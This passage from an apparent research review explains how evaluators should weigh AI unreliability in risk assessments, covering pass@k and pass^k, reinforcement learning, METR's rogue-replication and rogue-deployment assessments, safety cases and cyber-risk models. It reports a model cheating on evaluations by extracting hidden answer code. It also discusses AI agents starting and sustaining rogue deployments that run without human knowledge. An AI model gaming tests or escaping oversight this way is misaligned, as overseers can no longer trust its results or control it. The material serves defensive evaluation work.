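In other experiments, trained models have solved problems that the original models almost certainly could not have solved in the same number of attempts. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write precise specifications of what a program should do. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 85.7% of the problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after. The trained model solved 33 problems that the original did not, and missed one that the original solved.

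Averages can hide such gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some problems that the model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) likewise concludes that when the original model overtakes the trained one at large k, this reflects how training redistributed success among problems, not an absolute ceiling.

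Yue and colleagues had suggested that training on tasks with many rounds of interaction might go further. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested this on four kinds of task and found that the trained models outperformed the originals at every number of attempts, mainly because they recovered better from mistakes. In the same situation, a trained model chose a better next action than the original in only 47% of cases in programming and 43% in a navigation game. After a deliberately inserted mistake, it did so in about two-thirds of cases in both. Starting from the same mistakes, the trained model completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original.

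These were small models, but the result matters for threats in which a single mistake ends the attempt. Training could greatly improve a model's score on a cyber range that allows unlimited mistakes without making it any less likely to set off an alarm. Zhu and colleagues also found that the advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, when the models had only a few turns.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tries to reconcile the two sides by asking what the model can do before training. If it sometimes completes the whole task, training can make it succeed more often, a case Qu calls "easy RL". If it can do every step but never combines them, training may have nothing to reward. In Qu's experiments, some small models could do every step reliably and still failed to improve. A modest number of worked examples combining all the steps was enough to get training started.

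*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows how to estimate this in advance by calculating how many groups of attempts are likely to contain a success. With groups of eight, a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts would have at least one success in about 77 of every 1,000 groups. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts would have a success in about one of every 12,500 groups, so a short training run would probably teach it nothing.

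A teacher can supply successes the model doesn't produce on its own. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used pass@k to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, provided guidance on those, and then applied reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose. Imitation can also make a model more consistent without reinforcement learning. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained a small model on records of a stronger model's work. By choosing which of the longer records to use, they raised from 9 to 14 the number of tasks the small model solved in at least six of eight attempts.

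### How far pass@k predicts the result of training

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* warned in November 2026 that pass@k neither predicts nor bounds performance after training. AuXSpec and Zhu and colleagues both found trained models that beat the original at every k tested, which supports the claim that pass@k doesn't bound performance.

Pass@k alone isn't enough to predict how much training will improve a model. The framework paper compares Qwen3.8-27B before and after training on each of the 507 business tasks. Its observed success rate rose on 291, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90, though many of the smaller changes were probably due to chance. The average gain was 14.5 percentage points on banking support and only 3.9 on retail.

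Pass@k can still be informative. Qu cites a study by Kang and colleagues in which pass@k at large k predicted the outcome of reinforcement learning much better than the model's accuracy before training did. The results on the business tasks also fit Yue and colleagues' view, since training nearly tripled the number of tasks solved every time but hardly changed the share solved at least once.

### What to try before relying on unreliability

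Before treating a low pass^k as a barrier to an attack, an evaluator should try the remedies that a likely attacker could use:

- Give the model the best check the attacker would have, let it retry with feedback, and score the result of the whole process.
- For tasks with comparable answers, use the existing trials to find how often the right answer was the most common one. This shows where voting would help without running the model again.
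- Have someone with the attacker's expected skills supervise the model, and record how many mistakes they catch and how long it takes.
- If the attacker could train the model, train it briefly on similar tasks and measure pass^k again on tasks it has not seen.

The last test matters most for models with public weights, which anyone with enough computing power can train. It matters for closed models too, because their developers keep training them. On AISI's range, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed 6 runs in 10, up from 3.

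A high pass@k with a low pass^k is an early warning because the model already produces some successes that these remedies can use. In Li and colleagues' 20 trials per task, Kimi-K3 succeeded sometimes but not always on 408 of the 507 tasks, compared with 129 for GPT-6 Astra. On each of those 408 tasks, a check could pick out a success and training could reinforce it. MiniMax-M2.5 failed every trial on 504 tasks, so there were almost no successes to select or reinforce. The predicted delay of about two years between 50% and 99% reliability assumes that an attacker waits for better models, but a remedy that suits the task could make the delay much shorter.

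A high pass@k can be a false warning, because with enough attempts a model may guess an answer that it could never find dependably. The evaluator should therefore read some of the successful transcripts. A low pass@k doesn't prove the model is safe either, since a stronger model or a human expert could supply the missing examples.

Models are likely to stay unreliable longest on tasks where nobody can tell success from failure in time to use the information. An intruder often doesn't know whether a command has alerted the defenders, so there may be no result to check or score to train on. An intruder with a working copy of the target's monitoring system would have both the result and the score.

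## Combining the results in a risk assessment

An assessor who has a success rate for every stage can estimate the chance that an attacker completes the whole threat pathway. The pathway below is invented, and its rates already include any remedies the attacker could use.

- Stage A is preparation in private. Each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and the attacker has time for ten.
- Stage B also allows harmless failures. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success, and the attacker can make five.
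- Stage C allows one attempt, with an 80% chance of success.
- In stage D, an AI system has to keep running for 90 days, with a 98% chance each day of avoiding a terminal failure.

The assessor uses pass@k for stages A and B, pass@1 for stage C and pass^90 for stage D. Each rate describes an attacker who has already passed the earlier stages, so the assessor can multiply the rates.

| Stage | One attempt or day | Whole stage | Overall chance if attempts or days failed half as often | Overall chance if the stage were certain |
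|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 97.2% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| B | 50% | 96.9% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| C | 80% | 80% | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| D | 98% | 16.2% | 30.5% | 75.3% |

The overall chance is 12%. With only one attempt each at A and B, it would be 2%. If every attempt at A and B carried a 5% risk of terminal failure, it would be 10%.

Stage D limits the overall chance the most, even though its 98% rate is the highest in the second column. Raising that rate to 99.5% a day would increase the overall chance to 48%. Raising it to 99.9% would increase the overall chance to 69% and make C the weakest stage.

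Multiplying the four rates in the second column gives 11.8%, which is close to the right answer only because two errors nearly cancel. Ignoring the retries makes the result too low, and treating D as a single day makes it too high by nearly the same factor. Using best-of-ten scores for all four stages would give 97%.

Ten independent attempts at the whole pathway would produce 1.2 successes on average, with a 73% chance of at least one. If all ten always had the same outcome, the average would still be 1.2, but the chance of at least one success would be 12%.

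### How uncertain rates widen the answer

Suppose the rates for A, B and C each came from ten trials, and the rate for D came from 100 days of operation with two terminal failures. The table varies one rate at a time across its 95% confidence interval.

| Stage | Evidence | Interval for one attempt or day | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 successes in 10 | 7% to 65% | 6% to 13% |
| B | 5 successes in 10 | 19% to 81% | 8% to 13% |
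| C | 8 successes in 10 | 44% to 97% | 7% to 15% |
| D | 98 days in 100 | 93.0% to 99.8% | 0.1% to 61% |

The interval for D is by far the narrowest, but it has by far the largest effect on the overall range, because the calculation raises the rate to the 90th power. Extra testing should therefore go to D. If that testing found 20 terminal failures in 1,000 days, the overall range would narrow to between 5% and 25%.

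Uncertainty about a success rate also changes the overall chance. If the daily rate for D is equally likely to be 97% or 99%, the overall chance rises to about 18%, although the average rate is still 98%. Uncertainty has the opposite effect when retries are allowed. If the rate for A is equally likely to be 5% or 55%, the overall chance falls to 9%. An assessor should therefore calculate the overall chance for each plausible rate and average the results.

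### Unreliability in METR's assessments

In November 2025, METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then OpenAI's newest coding model, for two threats: speeding up AI research more than tenfold and rogue replication. The model had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes.

To leave a margin for progress, METR projected the trend in OpenAI's models forward by six months. It used the high end of the range and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had similar models internally for 60 days before release. That gave a 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most ways of projecting the trend would give less than 20 hours, which it still considered too low for either threat. It set no matching danger level for 80% success. Unless robustness improved significantly, however, it expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon,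 so agents would fail more than one in five day-long tasks.

The argument about research depends on how long it takes people to check the AI's work. A tenfold speed-up leaves them less than a tenth of the original time, and reviewing AI-written code in detail probably takes longer than that in at least some areas. The AI would therefore have to work almost unsupervised. A failure wouldn't end the research, but each one would take up people's time. The argument would be weaker for research where automatic tests can do most of the checking.

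For rogue replication, METR points to possible terminal failures, such as discovery by the police or fraud prevention teams. It concludes that an agent would need to be much more reliable in much more complex operations. It doesn't estimate how often discovery would happen, and one agent's time horizon can't show whether a population of copies would survive.

A time horizon also doesn't account for retries, because it is based on the average success rate of single runs. One of METR's checks gives a rough idea of how much retries could add. To find out whether its tasks could measure stronger models, METR combined the results of many agents, using the best agent on each task. This composite had a 50% horizon of about 10 hours. That figure is too high, because METR chose the best agents after seeing the results, but it is still below 20 hours. The conclusion would therefore probably hold with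 some allowance for retries.

Models released around that time show why an assessor needs time horizons at more than one success rate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Estimating that horizon by dividing the model's 50% horizon by four would have given 72 minutes. Its 50% horizon was nearly 80% longer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, but its 80% horizon was slightly shorter.

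By June 2026 the measurement itself had become a problem. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated 50% horizon depended almost entirely on how to score such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
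|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice had made a difference of only about an hour. An attacker gains nothing from a model that finds the answer key to a test, so cheating shouldn't count as success in a risk estimate. But cheating on a run doesn't show that the model couldn't have done the task honestly. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI.

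Evidence from ordinary use can fill part of the gap. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which rated the catastrophic risk as very low. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but came to agree because of later evidence about Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research. Months of public use amount to a very large number of attempts. If no success is reported, reliable success is unlikely, provided that people tried and would have reported succeeding.

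METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* uses unreliability in a way closer to the four-stage example. It covers AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assesses whether they could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. The agents need to succeed only once to start a rogue deployment, but must succeed every day to keep it running. METR expected robustness to rise substantially within months, so it did not present the current lack of robustness as a lasting barrier.

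METR's later plans would measure terminal failure more directly. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describes a safety case as a document that developers maintain until they retire the system.

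The simplest safety case for an AI system is that it is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call this an inability argument in *Safety Cases*. A red team, playing the attacker, works out how someone could cause the harm. It then designs safe "proxy tasks" that any system capable of carrying out those plans could also do. The developer shows that the system fails these tasks even after training on human demonstrations. The developer must also argue that the system will keep failing for as long as it is in use, and that real attackers are unlikely to find much better strategies than the red team did.

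Training the system before the test accounts for one of the main ways to make it more reliable. It is harder to decide how many failures show that the system can't do the task. As an example of an acceptable risk, Clymer and colleagues suggest a chance of catastrophe below 0.1% over the whole period of use. If attackers made 1,000 independent attempts in that time, each attempt's chance of success would have to be below about one in a million. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million failures in a row. In practice, the developer has to show that the system is far from being able to do the task at all, or that later stages would stop the attack.

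Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work out such an argument for cyberattacks. Their main example is a claim that the AI can't raise someone with technical training but little security knowledge to the level of a junior security professional. The evidence comes from puzzles about finding and exploiting software flaws, where finding a hidden string proves success. The puzzles include no risk of getting caught, so a good score may overstate what the attacker could do in a real network, which would make the assessment err on the side of caution.

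Leaving out retries, by contrast, understates the risk. Goemans and colleagues specify each type of attacker's skill, budget and time, but not the number of attempts. The attacker in their example has up to $1,000 and several weeks. At AISI's reported costs for a full run of The Last Ones, $1,000 would pay for 11 runs with Claude Opus 4.5 or 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the success rate were only 0.1%, ten test runs would almost certainly all fail, but 840 independent attempts would have a 57% chance of at least one success.

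Under the template, developers should test at least the attacks that need the least skill, because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. With an unreliable model, the most dangerous attack may be one that takes more skill but allows hundreds of private attempts. Developers should therefore consider both the skill an attack needs and the number of private attempts it allows when choosing which attacks to test.

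Both papers leave a margin for progress. Goemans and colleagues set the danger thresholds conservatively, in case attackers get more out of the system than evaluators did. Clymer and colleagues would also test easier versions of a dangerous task, and its separate parts, to see how far the system is from doing the whole task. Measuring such a margin in percentage points can be misleading. In the worked example, a 1.5-point improvement in the daily rate quadruples the overall chance. Better measures are the change in the overall chance, or the time that progress would need to close the margin.

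That time may be short. In November 2025, OpenAI expected its models to reach its "High" level of cyber capability soon. Eight months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in a new family as High and relied on safeguards to limit the risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had predicted that early safety cases would probably rest on inability, but that developers would need other arguments as capabilities grew.

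### Risk models that count attempts

Goemans and colleagues deliberately avoid a numerical risk threshold, because they think it would suggest more precision than current methods can provide. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, agree that the numbers are uncertain but publish them anyway, so that experts can see exactly where they disagree. The project, led by the research organisation SaferAI, models nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, the expected damage in a year is

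number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose 20 groups each made ten attempts a year at the four-stage pathway, and each success caused $5 million of damage. The expected damage would be about $122 million a year. This average is the same whether or not the attempts are independent, but dependence between them affects how much the damage varies from year to year and the chance of a year with no successful attack.

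Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success by breaking it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. Every step in a model has to succeed. The chance of completing a step depends on whether the attacker can try several techniques or has to choose one. If two independent techniques have success rates of 50% and 30%, an attacker who can try both succeeds 65% of the time, while one who has to choose succeeds at most 50% of the time. The models sometimes treat failures during preparation as lowering the number of attempts instead of the chance of success, which avoids counting them twice.

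The models handle dependence between steps in several ways:

- Experts estimate the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one.
- The estimates also depend on the AI's benchmark score, so a more capable AI can raise the success rates at many steps together.
- If an attack uses the same tactic several times, experts give one estimate for all the uses. An intruder who has found a way to move between machines can often use it again, so multiplying separate rates could give much too low an answer.
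- The simulation takes all its estimates from one expert at a time, which keeps optimistic estimates together and pessimistic ones together.

Estimating the chance of each step given success at the previous one is enough only if success at that step implies success at all the earlier ones. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and half of all targets are badly defended. The attacker has a 90% chance at each step against those targets and a 30% chance against the rest. The true chance of completing the attack on a random target is 17%. Raising the average success rate of 60% to the tenth power gives only 0.6%. An expert who considered only the previous step would estimate a 75% chance at each step after the first, which gives 4.5% overall. The expert has to take into account that an attacker who has passed nine steps is almost certainly facing a badly defended target.

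The models also have a limitation that comes from their benchmarks. They represent an AI's ability by the hardest task it can complete in a single attempt. An AI that solved that task by luck would therefore get the same rating as one that solves it every time, although their chances of completing a long attack could be very different.

In a risk assessment, quantities such as the number of attackers may be more uncertain than success rates, and measuring pass^k more accurately would not reduce that uncertainty. For one ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues compared nine human experts with simulated experts played by a language model. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts often gave lower estimates of quantities, by up to 70%. The human experts also disagreed with one another far more about quantities than about probabilities.

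Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. For now, such a model is more useful for showing which step or assumption matters most (D in the four-stage example) than for deciding whether the total risk is acceptable.

### What a report should state

Some standards for reporting already exist. METR (2025) describes two that its staff helped to write. STREAM covers the information companies should publish to show that their evaluations are rigorous, and in 2025 it focused on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. To let readers repeat calculations like those above, a report should also state:

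- **Successes and trials for each task.** The report should also say how it scored cheating, refusals and software faults.
- **Pass@k, pass@1 and pass^k side by side.** The values of k should come from the threat, and each score needs a confidence interval.
- **The budget per attempt.** Tokens, hours and dollars allow a reader to work out how many attempts a given attacker could afford.
- **The cost of failure.** For each stage, the report should say what ends the attack, how likely that is per attempt, and whether the test included it. If nobody measured it, the report should give the range it assumed.
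- **The remedies tried.** The report should give the scores before and after each one. A reader also needs to know which remedies a likely attacker could use but the evaluator did not test.
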